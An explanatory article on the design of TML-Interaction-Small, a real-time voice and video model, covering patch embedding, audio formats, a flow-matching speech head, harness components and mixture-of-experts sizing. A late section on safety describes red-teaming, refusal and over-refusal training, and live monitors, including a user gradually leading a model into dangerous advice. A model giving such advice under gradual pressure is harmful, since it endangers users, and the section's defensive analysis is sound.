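The lab's system cuts each image frame into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, called patches. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 16 columns and 12 rows, or 192 patches. Many vision models use smaller patches, such as 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, the same frame needs 6.25 times as many patches.

| Frame size in pixels | Patches of 40 × 40 | Patches of 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 320 × 240 | 48 | 300 |
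| 640 × 480 | 192 | 1,200 |
| 1,280 × 720 | 576 | 3,600 |

A 40-by-40-pixel patch contains 1,600 pixels with three color values each, or 4,800 numbers. The simplest way to turn these into a vector is to multiply them by one matrix. The hMLP (hierarchical multilayer perceptron) builds the vector in stages. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) introduced it with a version that merges squares of 2 by 2 pixels into larger squares until they reach 16 by 16. At each stage, the network applies a matrix, rescales the result, and passes it through a nonlinear function, because several matrices in a row would otherwise be no more powerful than one.

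Inkling's version has four layers. With Inkling's settings, the sizing rule in vLLM's published code gives the first three layers squares of 5 by 5 pixels, then 10 by 10, then 40 by 40. The last layer joins each patch to the patch at the same position in the next video frame. The output is one vector for each pair, so a single token can carry a little information about movement, and a second of video needs half as many tokens as it would without the pairing.

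No patch influences its neighbors during this process. The hMLP was designed this way for a training method that hides some patches and has the model fill them in, because a network that mixes neighboring patches would carry information about the hidden patches into the visible ones. In an image-classification test, replacing the single matrix with an hMLP raised accuracy from 82.20% to 82.54% and added less than 1% to the computation. A front end built from convolutions, which do mix neighboring pixels across patch borders, reached 82.57% but needed about 8% more computation.

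This result gives only limited support to the lab's choice. In that test, the hMLP fed a 12-layer vision transformer trained specifically to recognize images. The hMLP was a better front end for an image encoder, but the test didn't show that a model could do without the rest of the encoder. In TML-Interaction-Small, the main transformer has to do the rest of the encoder's work as well as everything else.

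Video could easily take up most of the model's input. If the camera sends ten 640-by-480 frames a second and the model joins them in pairs, as Inkling's code allows, each 200-millisecond chunk would hold 192 image tokens and perhaps four audio tokens. A minute of video would then add 57,600 tokens to the sequence, or 11,520 at two frames a second. The lab hasn't disclosed the frame rate or resolution, but it warns that continuous audio and video "accumulate context quickly". Hugging Face's team hadn't tested Inkling on video when they described it, so Inkling provides no evidence of how well joining frames in pairs works.

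### Text, and the bag of embeddings

Text takes the ordinary path. The model has a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and embedding a token means looking up its row. On the way out, an unembedding layer compares the transformer's output vector, h, with a vector uᵢ for each token i and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / sum over all tokens j of exp(uⱼ · h)

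The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products, so the score is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Inkling's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. The lab hasn't explained what text TML-Interaction-Small produces while it is talking. The text could be the words it is about to say, a request to the background model, or something for the user's screen.

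All the input vectors have the same length, whether they come from text, an image patch or a slice of sound, so the transformer can process them together. When the camera is off, a chunk has no image vectors.

It is less clear how the model handles the vectors in its "bag of embeddings". In machine learning, a bag usually means a collection whose order doesn't matter, and programs often reduce a bag to one vector by adding up its contents. The model might add all the vectors in a chunk together, or it might keep them as separate tokens. Inkling keeps them separate. vLLM's code reserves a position in the sequence for every patch and every audio frame and puts the finished vectors there, next to the embedded text. According to a comment in the code, Inkling has no cross-modal fusion, meaning that no separate component combines sound with images. The lab still calls the fusion "early" because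 the main transformer combines them through attention, starting in its first layer.

The May model probably keeps its image patches separate too. Adding 192 patch vectors together would lose each patch's position in the picture, so a hand in the top left corner would look the same as a hand in the bottom right. It might still add together sound and text from the same moment, which would shorten the sequence slightly.

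If the tokens are separate, a user who asks "Is this total right?" with the camera off gives the model four tokens in each chunk. If the user also holds up a receipt to a 640-by-480 camera, a chunk can contain 196 tokens. The server has 200 milliseconds to process a chunk in both cases.

### Speech out

Producing speech is harder than taking it in, because there are many good ways to say the next syllable. The pitch could rise or fall, and the vowel could be longer or shorter. A network trained to predict the energy in each frequency band with the least squared error would learn to predict the average of these possibilities. Averaging several clear pronunciations blurs them, so the speech would sound muffled.

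Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by having their model assign a probability to each of the 16 levels and choose among them, as a language model does with words. In their tests of speech generation, the model got 4.3% of words wrong, compared with 9.5% and 11.4% when it used two other speech formats. But it chose the level for each of the 80 bands independently, so if the next frame could be either of two quite different sounds, some bands could follow one and some the other.

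TML-Interaction-Small takes in audio as dMel but outputs it through a flow head, a small module that generates all the bands of a frame together and isn't limited to 16 levels. Those two properties are likely reasons for the choice, though the lab hasn't given any. The flow head uses flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues developed for generating images in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022).

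Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data through a series of small changes. Each training example starts with a real piece of data, x₁, which here would be a mel frame from recorded speech. The software draws random noise, x₀, of the same size, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At time 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at time 1 it is the real frame. In between, it moves along a straight line at a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network, v, receives the mixture and the time and has to predict that velocity. In a flow head it also needs the transformer's output vector, h, which carries the information about what to say. The training objective is to minimize

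the average of ‖v(xₜ, t, h) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the true one. The formula in the original paper has no h, because it covers generation without instructions, and it includes a tiny amount of leftover noise at time 1 that is omitted here. The lab hasn't published its own version.

The network can't predict this velocity exactly, because many lines between noise and data cross at any given point and its input doesn't identify which line the point came from. It learns the average velocity of all the lines through that point, weighted by how likely each one is. Lipman and colleagues proved that this average is the right target, because noise that follows the average velocities from time 0 to time 1 ends up distributed like the real data. The averages are too hard to calculate directly, but their paper shows that training on one random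 line at a time adjusts the network in the same direction on average.

To generate a frame, the software starts with fresh noise. At each step, it runs the network to compute the velocity, then moves the values a short way in that direction. This is Euler's method, which takes one run of the network per step, as *StocBench* (2026) notes in a test of such models.

A single band is enough to show why this avoids the blur. Suppose the band's next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, in arbitrary units, and the random noise happens to be 0.6. In a case this simple, the average velocity can be calculated exactly. Four steps then give:

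| Time | Value | Velocity | Value after a step of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | −0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | −0.337 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.516 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.495 | 2.020 | 1.000 |

At first the value moves toward 0, the average of the two possibilities, because pure noise contains no information about which one to choose. By the halfway point it is clearly nearer to 1 than to −1, and the velocity moves it the rest of the way to 1. Starting noise of −0.6 would have ended at −1. Either way, the result is one of the two real possibilities. In a full frame, all 80 bands move at once and each band's velocity depends on the others, so they can all end at values that belong to the same sound.

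More steps give a better result but take more time. A single step from time 0 to time 1 would have taken the value from 0.6 to exactly 0, the blurred average again, while two steps would have ended at about 0.54. Lipman and colleagues found that straight lines made generation faster than the curved paths of earlier diffusion models, which also turn noise into data. That speed would suit a system with little time to spare.

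The lab hasn't said how many steps its flow head takes, how large the head is, or whether it generates one frame at a time or a whole chunk at once. If each chunk had four frames and each frame took eight steps, the head would run 32 times per micro-turn, so it would have to be far smaller than the main transformer to be practical.

The result is still a mel spectrogram, which a loudspeaker can't play. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency band is but not how the sound waves line up in time, so another component, usually a small network called a vocoder, has to fill that in. Bai and colleagues trained theirs separately from the language model and tried versions with 1 million and 12 million parameters. The lab's diagram stops at the mel features, and its post doesn't mention a vocoder. The lab says it trained "all components" together from scratch, but it's unclear whether that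 includes whatever produces the final sound.

The lab also hasn't explained how the model keeps track of its own speech. The generated sound has to go back into the transformer as vectors, and the simplest way would be to round the new mel frames to dMel levels and embed them like the user's speech.

### What would an encoder add?

A more conventional system would first pass the user's speech through an encoder like the one in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. That encoder also starts from a mel spectrogram, but it passes the frames through many transformer layers before the language model receives anything. Other systems convert speech into a limited set of codes. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of audio models, describes two common sources for these codes: a neural codec, which is a network trained to compress sound, and a pretrained speech encoder such as HuBERT,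 whose outputs developers sort into groups. Some conventional systems also keep the cascade's separate speech synthesizer for the reply.

The usual argument for removing the encoder is speed. The Decoder also credits the lab's minimal preprocessing with saving time, but neither it nor the lab gives a measurement. The saving in computation is probably small. The HuBERT encoder that Bai and colleagues tested has 95 million parameters and produces 50 frames per second, so it would process 10 frames in a 200-millisecond chunk. The main transformer uses 12 billion parameters on each of perhaps four audio tokens in the same chunk, so the encoder would add about 2% to the computation needed to process the chunk.

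Delay is probably the larger problem. Many encoders were trained on complete recordings, where they could use later sounds to interpret earlier ones. Developers can delay processing until some later audio arrives, or they can give the encoder short pieces of audio and accept worse results. A separate synthesizer causes a similar delay because it needs some finished text before it can start. It also has to infer the right tone from the words, whereas a flow head works directly from the transformer's output and can take account of how the user sounded.

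A second argument is that an encoder trained for one purpose keeps only the information that served that purpose. If its developers then freeze it, the language model can't recover the rest. HuBERT's codes retain the words but lose much of the speaker's voice. When Bai and colleagues rebuilt speech from them, the recognizer's error rate was 8.71%, about four times as high as with dMel. When they added background music or a second, quieter voice, rebuilding the speech failed with HuBERT and with another learned format, SpeechTokenizer, but still worked with dMel. A voice assistant has to handle sound like this when someone uses it in a kitchen with the radio on.

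dMel also did better in speech recognition tests. Bai and colleagues trained the same 258-million-parameter model on 960 hours of speech with each format. On clean recordings, it got 4.2% of words wrong with dMel, 5.8% with HuBERT's codes and 6.9% with SpeechTokenizer. The HuBERT version reduced each frame to one of only 200 codes. The tests didn't include a Whisper-like encoder, which passes on a full vector for each frame and so can keep far more than a single code can. They are good evidence that dMel is better than a small set of codes, but how it compares with a good encoder that passes on full vectors remains open.

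The *dMel* paper also reports that training one model to both recognize and generate speech raised its recognition errors from 4.2% to 7.5%, though its generation hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the model also needed to learn from ordinary text. A rival model that did both tasks but started from a pretrained language model had an error rate of 3.5%. Thinking Machines Lab may not have the same problem, because it trains at a much larger scale, with 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video for Inkling. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained component helps mainly by bringing in what it has learned from other data. A model trained from scratch needs enough data of its own to learn the same things.

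The lack of an encoder seems most likely to cause problems with images. The Decoder suggests that the model could have trouble with fine visual detail such as text, and the patch size gives some reason to think so. If the letters on a screen are 8 pixels wide and the lines are 16 pixels apart, one patch covers about a dozen characters, and a single vector has to preserve all of them. A vision encoder would typically use smaller patches and let them all exchange information before the language model processes them. In a transformer that processes its input in order, earlier patches can't attend to later ones, although the tokens that follow the image can attend to them all.

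Inkling's results show that the way images enter the model doesn't prevent it from reading text in them. According to Thinking Machines' model card, Inkling answered 78.1% of the questions correctly on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts, which are full of small labels. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 77.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2% and Claude Fable 5 86.5%.

MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, isolates reading more directly because it has one version with typed questions and another with the questions inside the images. In the vLLM team's run, Inkling scored 70.2% with typed questions and 3.5 percentage points lower, 66.7%, when it had to read them from the image.

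Those tests demanded much less of the visual input than a live conversation would. The large Inkling model has more than three times as many active parameters as TML-Interaction-Small, and it had a still image and plenty of time. Hugging Face's team tried it on photographs of a screen with watermarks over the questions and noticed that it tended to copy out the text in an image before answering. At its "high" reasoning setting, it got all five questions right but used 2,100 to 3,900 tokens on each. TML-Interaction-Small would have to leave that much writing to the background model while the user waited.

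Inkling's software can also enlarge an image before cutting it into patches, which spreads small letters over more tokens. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches. This adds little computation for a single photograph, but a live system would have to process the extra patches for every frame it enlarged. One of the lab's example requests, "tell me when I've written a bug in my code", depends on reading small text from live video. The lab hasn't published a test of how small the text can be, or a comparison of the same model with and without an image encoder.

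## Which helper systems does the model do without, and which remain?

Most voice assistants depend on separate software around the model, called a harness, to detect turns, handle interruptions and connect the components. Thinking Machines Lab argues for TML-Interaction-Small mainly by arguing against this harness. The model takes over most of the harness's work, but a second model handles some of it, and ordinary software still does the rest.

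### The parts of a harness

*FireRedChat* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice system of the same name from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, which has all the usual parts. Its voice-activity detector examines the sound in 10-millisecond steps. A numerical profile of the main user's voice helps the detector ignore a television or another person in the room. If it detects the main user during a reply, the system pauses playback at once.

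A speech recognizer transcribes the user's words, and an end-of-turn predictor labels the transcript so far as finished or unfinished. The predictor is a small text classifier that the team trained on about 830,000 complete and cut-off utterances. When the turn is finished, a dialogue manager decides whether to call a tool such as web search. A language model then writes the reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud.

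| Component | Its job in FireRedChat | What does that job in TML-Interaction-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-activity detector | detects the main user's voice | the main transformer, which receives all the sound |
| End-of-turn predictor | judges whether the user has finished | the transformer, by generating speech or silence in each chunk |
| Interruption handler | pauses playback when the user speaks | the transformer, by switching to silence |
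| Speech recognizer | turns speech into text | no separate part, because the transformer takes in the sound itself |
| Speech synthesizer | turns the reply into speech | the flow head, plus whatever makes the final waveform |
| Dialogue manager | calls tools and keeps track of context | the transformer, with a background model for longer tasks |

The model decides five times a second whether to speak or stay silent, and this one decision replaces the detector, the predictor and the interruption handler. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the model needs no separate component to detect whether a person has paused to think, is correcting a mistake, wants a reply or is giving up the turn. It also has to determine whom the person is addressing. FireRedChat uses its voice profile of the main user to ignore other people, but the profile doesn't help when that user turns to talk to a friend. A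 model that processes the words might detect the change.

A company that needs a written record of its customer calls would probably still have to run a speech recognizer alongside the model, since the lab hasn't said that the model transcribes what it hears.

### Why a simple detector limits a capable model

The lab objects that parts of the harness, such as the voice-activity detector, are "meaningfully less intelligent than the model itself", yet they control when the model can act. One of its examples is the request "interrupt when I say something wrong". Suppose a user makes that request and then rehearses a talk: "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991, and within a year Germany was reunified, which meant that…" The wall fell in 1989. A large language model could easily catch the mistake, but in a turn-based system it receives nothing until the user stops. The voice-activity detector is running,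 but it can only detect that someone is speaking. A semantic detector would examine the words, find that the sentence is unfinished and keep waiting, so the request fails even though each component works correctly.

Visual requests fail in a similar way. The lab writes that a commercial system asked to count push-ups might say "Sure thing!" and then wait for a spoken cue that never comes. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in the published software behind Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. While nobody is speaking, the server stores video frames without passing them to the model, so the app has to request an analysis at regular intervals. If it did so every five seconds, someone doing a push-up every two seconds would hear the count jump by two or three.

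The lab cites *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, to argue that better detectors won't solve this in the long run. Sutton observes that researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake these systems. In one of his examples, a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.

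The lab expects turn-taking to follow this pattern. A harness needs special components for each new kind of interaction, such as live translation or sports commentary. If the model handles all these interactions itself, training a larger model on more data should improve all of them.

The analogy is fairly loose, because much of a modern harness is learned from data. FireRedChat's team, for example, trained its voice-activity detector on 2,000 hours of speech. The hand-designed parts are the division of labor and rules such as "pause whenever the main user speaks". But the lab also made design choices like these, including the 200-millisecond chunk and the split between the interaction model and the background model. Sutton's essay doesn't show which of these choices will last.

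The essay also concedes that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and a recent experiment is consistent with this. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) compared a small trained end-of-turn predictor with a simple timing rule based on Silero VAD, using 1,673 silences from 11 real conversations. Each method wrongly ended the turn in 1 of 37 pauses after which the speaker continued. The timing rule detected 95.6% of finished turns before an 800-millisecond timeout, compared with 12.5% for the trained predictor.

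The practical difference was smaller than those percentages suggest, because any turn a method missed still ended at the timeout. The average delay was 656 milliseconds with the rule and 770 with the predictor. Thirty-seven pauses are also too few to measure errors precisely. Still, the result shows that replacing a rule with a learned component doesn't always help. It is weak evidence about large models, since Braun's predictor added only about 183,000 trainable parameters to a speech recognizer.

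The lab's central prediction, that interaction improves with scale, also has not been tested publicly. The announcement gives interaction results for only one model size.

### What separate components are good for

Separate components make mistakes easier to trace. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request to act. For example, a user might say "Cancel my order", pause, and add "unless it has already shipped". If a system with a harness cancels the order during the pause, engineers can see from its log that the detector ended the turn too early. If a single network cancels it, they can record what the network did and when, but no separate component made the decision. Xu and colleagues note that an intermediate text stream,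 like Moshi's, shows some of the path to an action but not all of it.

Braun kept Voice-Light's components separate partly for this reason. The system can start preparing an answer during a pause, but it plays the answer only after the final transcript confirms the words it was based on. If the words have changed, it discards the answer. It also adds its own speech to the permanent record only after the user's browser confirms playing it. A programmer can check these rules in the code, whereas a micro-turn model has to learn similar behavior, and testing can show only how often it succeeds.

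Components are also easier to adjust and replace. A clinic whose patients speak slowly could change one number to lengthen the silence limit, or switch to a recognizer that handles the local dialect better. *FireRedChat* argues that end-to-end systems are hard to control and that changing a function often means retraining the whole model. TML-Interaction-Small can take some adjustments as spoken instructions. In one of the lab's tests, the user tells it to watch a video and "stay quiet" until something answers a question. Users can specify much more this way than with a silence limit, but the model may not follow the instruction.

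The harness also saves computation when nobody is talking. Suppose someone leaves an assistant on in the kitchen for an hour and talks with it for three minutes in total. TML-Interaction-Small would process 18,000 micro-turns, only 900 of them during conversation. A turn-based system would run its small detector for the whole hour and its large model only for the replies. But if the assistant is also supposed to notice a pan boiling over, it is hard to avoid running the large model all the time.

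A harness can add speech to a language model without retraining it. *Unit-Based Agent for Semi-Cascaded Full-Duplex Dialogue Systems* (2026) contrasts end-to-end models, which need a lot of data and training, with cascades, which are easy to deploy. The strongest evidence on how retraining affects a model's abilities comes from a system that combines a cascade with micro-turns.

### Moving the decision without moving the speech

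*DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) removes the voice-activity detector but keeps the speech recognizer and synthesizer. Every 0.6 seconds, the recognizer passes any new words to a language model, or a silence marker if there are none. The language model then outputs its own marker, which indicates, for example, that the user is still speaking, has finished, is interrupting or is only saying "okay". If it is the system's turn to speak, the language model then outputs the next few words of the reply.

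To build DuplexCascade, the researchers lightly retrained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an existing language model, on 50,000 text conversations cut into short pieces. Training took five hours on eight GPUs. On a benchmark of full-duplex conversation, DuplexCascade made the right choice about taking a turn 86% of the time, averaged across several situations. Freeze-Omni, which relies on an external detector, did so 49% of the time. This supports the lab's view that the language model should make these decisions. But in recordings of natural conversation, DuplexCascade was slow to take its turn, averaging 1.7 seconds compared with less than 0.3 seconds for Moshi.

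Yang and colleagues also measured what the change cost in general ability, using a set of spoken questions and instructions called VoiceBench:

| System | Language model | VoiceBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, unchanged | 69.7 |
| DuplexCascade | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lightly retrained | 65.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, unchanged, with a learned speech interface | 55.2 |
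| Moshi | a different model, trained for speech | 29.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the plain pipeline and DuplexCascade, which share a recognizer and a language model. Even light retraining lowered the score by about four points. Freeze-Omni's score fell far more with its language model unchanged, so leaving the language model alone doesn't guarantee that the score will hold. Moshi's low score is harder to interpret because it started from a different language model. The lab trained TML-Interaction-Small from scratch, so it had no finished text model to preserve. A fair test of how much the design lowers scores would compare it with a text-only model of the same size and training budget, which the lab hasn't published.

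DuplexCascade also shows that the lab's argument against the harness applies more strongly to the silence detector than to a streaming recognizer. The silence detector keeps the user's words from the language model until it is too late to interrupt. A streaming recognizer delivers them while the user is still talking, so DuplexCascade's language model would receive "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991" in time to correct the date, although the researchers didn't train it to interrupt users.

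JoyAI-VL-Interaction uses a similar division for live video. The Chinese retailer JD.com released this open model, which has about 8 billion parameters, in June 2026. Yao and colleagues share the lab's view that the model itself should decide when to act. Once a second, their model chooses to speak, stay silent or pass a task to a background model. Its speech recognizer and synthesizer only convert between speech and text, and anyone who deploys the system can replace them. According to its Hugging Face page, *JoyAI VL Interaction Preview*, the model runs on ordinary serving software, with an extra layer that manages the once-a-second decisions, memory and speech.

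The team used more than 4 million video clips, labeled second by second, to teach the model when to speak. Silence was the correct action in most of those seconds, so a model could have done well in training by hardly ever speaking. To counter this, the team weighted each repeated silence at 0.4 in the training objective and each decision to start speaking at 1.5.

The JoyAI-VL-Interaction team compared the finished system with the video-call assistants in the Doubao and Gemini apps on 58 cases, including counting, monitoring and live translation. Five raters scored the answers and their timing without knowing which system produced them. JoyAI-VL-Interaction won 77.6% of the comparisons with Doubao and 87.9% of those with Gemini. The team chose situations that favor a model able to speak unprompted, so these figures don't show that it is the better assistant overall. On SVI-Bench, a separate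 test of live interaction, it scored 29 out of 100 for speaking when an event called for it. That was the highest score among the five systems tested, but it is low enough to suggest that learned timing is still unreliable.

JoyAI-VL-Interaction's text can get ahead of its speech, because the synthesizer is outside the model and the model produces text faster than anyone can say it. If one sentence is still playing when the next is ready, the system shows the new sentence on screen and never speaks it. Yao and colleagues recommend turning speech off for uses with nearly continuous output, such as live commentary. Sentences shouldn't pile up in TML-Interaction-Small, because it generates its speech 200 milliseconds at a time.

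A separate recognizer also discards information. One of Thinking Machines Lab's sample requests is "Correct my mispronunciations as you hear them". A good recognizer usually writes the intended word with its correct spelling, so the mispronunciation never reaches a text-based model. The lab's case for bringing speech into the model is therefore stronger for requests that depend on how something was said, such as correcting an accent, than for those that depend only on the words, such as correcting a wrong date.

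A cascade may be enough for requests that depend on what the camera sees. The lab describes AURA as the closest earlier work to its own on speaking up in response to video. AURA's video model decides when to respond, while vLLM's *AURA Omni Native Pipeline* shows a separate speech recognizer before that model and a speech synthesizer after it.

### What still surrounds the model

Software on the user's device still has to record the sound and video, send them to a server every 200 milliseconds and play the speech that comes back. This software doesn't decide when anyone should talk. If the user isn't wearing headphones, the microphone can pick up the model's own voice from the loudspeaker. Xu and colleagues cite work on assistants that mistake this echo for an interruption. The lab hasn't said whether the user's device removes the echo or the model learns to ignore it. It acknowledges that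 very long sessions still need "careful context management", so that part of the dialogue manager's job isn't fully solved.

The largest remaining helper is the background model, which the lab hasn't named. It handles long reasoning and tool use. When the interaction model passes it a task, it sends the whole conversation. The interaction model then keeps talking and listening while results come back, and tries to mention them at a suitable moment. On BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, TML-Interaction-Small answered 75.7% correctly by itself and 96.5% with the background model's help.

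A speech synthesizer also played a part before the model was ever used, because the lab needed one to make training data for refusals.

### Refusals and live safeguards

A refusal written for a chat window can sound stiff when spoken, so the lab used a text-to-speech model to create examples of natural spoken refusals across a range of forbidden topics. It also included training data on over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. An automated red-teaming system, designed to provoke unsafe answers, generated conversations that run over several turns. The lab wanted the model to refuse the same things in speech as in text.

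The published evidence doesn't show whether this worked. TML-Interaction-Small refused 99.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and the rival models in the lab's comparison refused between 98% and 100%. But the lab ran this test in text. It hasn't published results for spoken requests, long conversations or requests that depend on something shown to the camera.

Synthetic speech may also be an imperfect substitute for real users. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Braun's end-of-turn predictor scored 0.93 on synthetic speech after training on similar recordings, but only 0.56 on real conversations. Refusals may transfer better to real speech, because recognizing a dangerous request depends less on fine details of timing than detecting the end of a turn does, but confirming this would take a test with real speakers.

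OpenAI's GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice model released in July 2026, also has safety training, but it adds safeguards outside the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects possible danger, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't described a comparable live monitor for its model.

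OpenAI's red-teamers tested GPT-Live's safety training with the outside safeguards switched off, so that these couldn't hide weaknesses in the model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that GPT-Live scored 98% on adversarial prompts about self-harm, up from 72% for Advanced Voice Mode, and 84% on those about mental health, up from 57%. Some of that improvement may come from OpenAI's choice of tests, which concentrated on areas where the older models did poorly. On prompts from real users, OpenAI found that the score for handling emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a decline that was not statistically significant.

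Unlike a turn detector, a live monitor is useful as a separate check on the model's judgment. If a user gradually leads the model into giving dangerous advice, that judgment has already failed, but a monitor that the user hasn't influenced may still catch the problem. This is a reason to keep a monitor, even though the lab's reasoning implies that it should be temporary because it is a harness component and probably less capable than the model it checks.

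Micro-turns leave such a monitor little time. It can check several seconds of a turn-based model's speech in advance, but TML-Interaction-Small is never more than a few hundred milliseconds ahead of the user. If a monitor needed 300 milliseconds per chunk, holding back the speech until each check finished would add 300 milliseconds to every reaction. If the speech were played immediately, the user would hear roughly one word before the monitor could stop it, and more if the speech became recognizably dangerous only at the end of a sentence.

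Thinking Machines Lab treats detecting dangerous requests across sound, video and text as an open problem. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the lab previewed the model, offered grants of $100,000 each and included detecting such requests and being able to "respond in time" as one of the suggested topics.

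## Why does the model have 276 billion parameters but use 12 billion at a time?

TML-Interaction-Small is a mixture of experts (MoE), a network in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The whole model has 276 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, but each token uses only about 12 billion of them, or 4.3%. All 276 billion still have to be in memory, but the computation per token is close to that of a 12-billion-parameter model, which helps the model keep up with micro-turns.

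Thinking Machines Lab has published only those two totals. Inkling-Small, the lab's open model with the same totals, is the best guide to how such a model might divide its parameters, although the two layouts may differ.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

After attention, each transformer layer applies a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

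Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 256 experts, and each token uses six of them. Two additional experts, called "shared" experts, process every token. *Ling 2.0 and MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that shared experts learn widely useful features so that the other experts don't each have to.

The router holds one list of learned numbers, rᵢ, for each expert. To process a token with vector x, the layer follows these steps:

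1. It computes a score for every expert, sᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. It keeps the six routed experts with the highest scores and adds the two shared ones.
3. It converts the eight scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It runs the eight experts on x and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.
5. It adds the result to the original x and passes the sum to the next layer.

The formula for the weights varies between models. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang serving software, gives Inkling's in logarithms. With the usual normalization, it amounts to

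wᵢ = σ(sᵢ) / sum of σ(sⱼ) over the eight experts

output = x + sum of wᵢ Eᵢ(x) over the eight experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out some rescaling and a small convolution that Inkling applies to the experts' combined output.

Suppose a smaller layer has four routed experts, A to D, and one shared expert, and each token uses two of the routed experts. The last two columns track one number in the output vector.

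| Expert | Score | σ(score) | Weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.394 | 3.0 | 1.18 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.269 | not used | not computed | – |
| C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.279 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.500 | not used | not computed | – |
| Shared | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.327 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

The layer adds 2.12 to the original number. The model doesn't run experts B and D for this token, though it may run them for the next one. The shared expert gets about a third of the weight here, and if its score were higher, it would get more and A and C would get less. LMSYS notes that this is unusual, because in most designs giving the shared experts more weight doesn't leave less for the others.

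Every MoE layer has its own router and experts, so a token's route changes from layer to layer. Each router chooses 6 of its layer's 256 experts, which allows about 369 billion combinations per layer.

Routers are difficult to train. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, which can make the router select it even more often, until most of the others are hardly used. *CS336 Lecture 4*, a set of lecture notes on MoE models, describes two remedies. Developers can add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective or give each expert an adjustable offset that makes it more or less likely to be selected. According to the newsletter Latent Space (2026), outside readers identified the second method in Inkling's release materials.

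### Where the 12 billion parameters are

The model selects six of 256 experts for each token, or 2.3%. The share of parameters in use is higher, at 4.3%, because every token also passes through the attention layers, the shared experts and a few other parts.

The developer olka-fi, in *Inkling Small MXFP4*, the notes to a compressed copy of Inkling-Small, counts 251 billion parameters in the routed experts of 39 layers. That works out to about 25 million parameters per expert. The model has 42 layers in all. The first two have ordinary dense feed-forward networks, and the third also has experts, which olka-fi left uncompressed. If the shared experts are the same size as the routed ones, the active parameters divide up roughly like this:

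| Part of Inkling-Small | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 40 layers | 257 billion | 6 billion |
| Shared experts, 40 layers | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Everything else | 17 billion | 4 billion |

The last row is the official totals minus the experts. It includes extra layers that help the model draft several tokens at once. It may also include a counting discrepancy, since olka-fi lists the uncompressed files at 532 GB, which is enough for 266 billion parameters at two bytes each rather than 276 billion.

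### Memory and computation

For each parameter a token uses, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the lab estimates computation the same way, as two operations per active parameter per token. For TML-Interaction-Small, this gives

2 × 12 billion = 24 billion operations per token

The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

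Memory depends on the total instead. The router doesn't select a token's experts until the token reaches their layer, and fetching them from slower storage at that point would cause a delay in every layer. The server therefore keeps all of them in GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the weights need

2 × 276 billion = 552 billion bytes, or 552 GB

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so both of its figures depend on its total size.

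| | MoE, 276 billion total, 12 billion active | Dense, 276 billion | Dense, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 552 GB | 552 GB | 24 GB |
| Operations per token | 24 billion | 552 billion | 24 billion |
| Weights read for one token alone | 24 GB | 552 GB | 24 GB |

The MoE does 23 times less arithmetic per token than a dense model with 276 billion parameters. The dense model would probably be more capable if trained on the same data, because it applies all its parameters to every token. Compared with a dense 12-billion-parameter model, the MoE does about the same amount of arithmetic but needs 23 times as much memory. Developers use the extra memory because the additional parameters let the model learn more. The lab hasn't published a comparison of TML-Interaction-Small with a dense model of either size.

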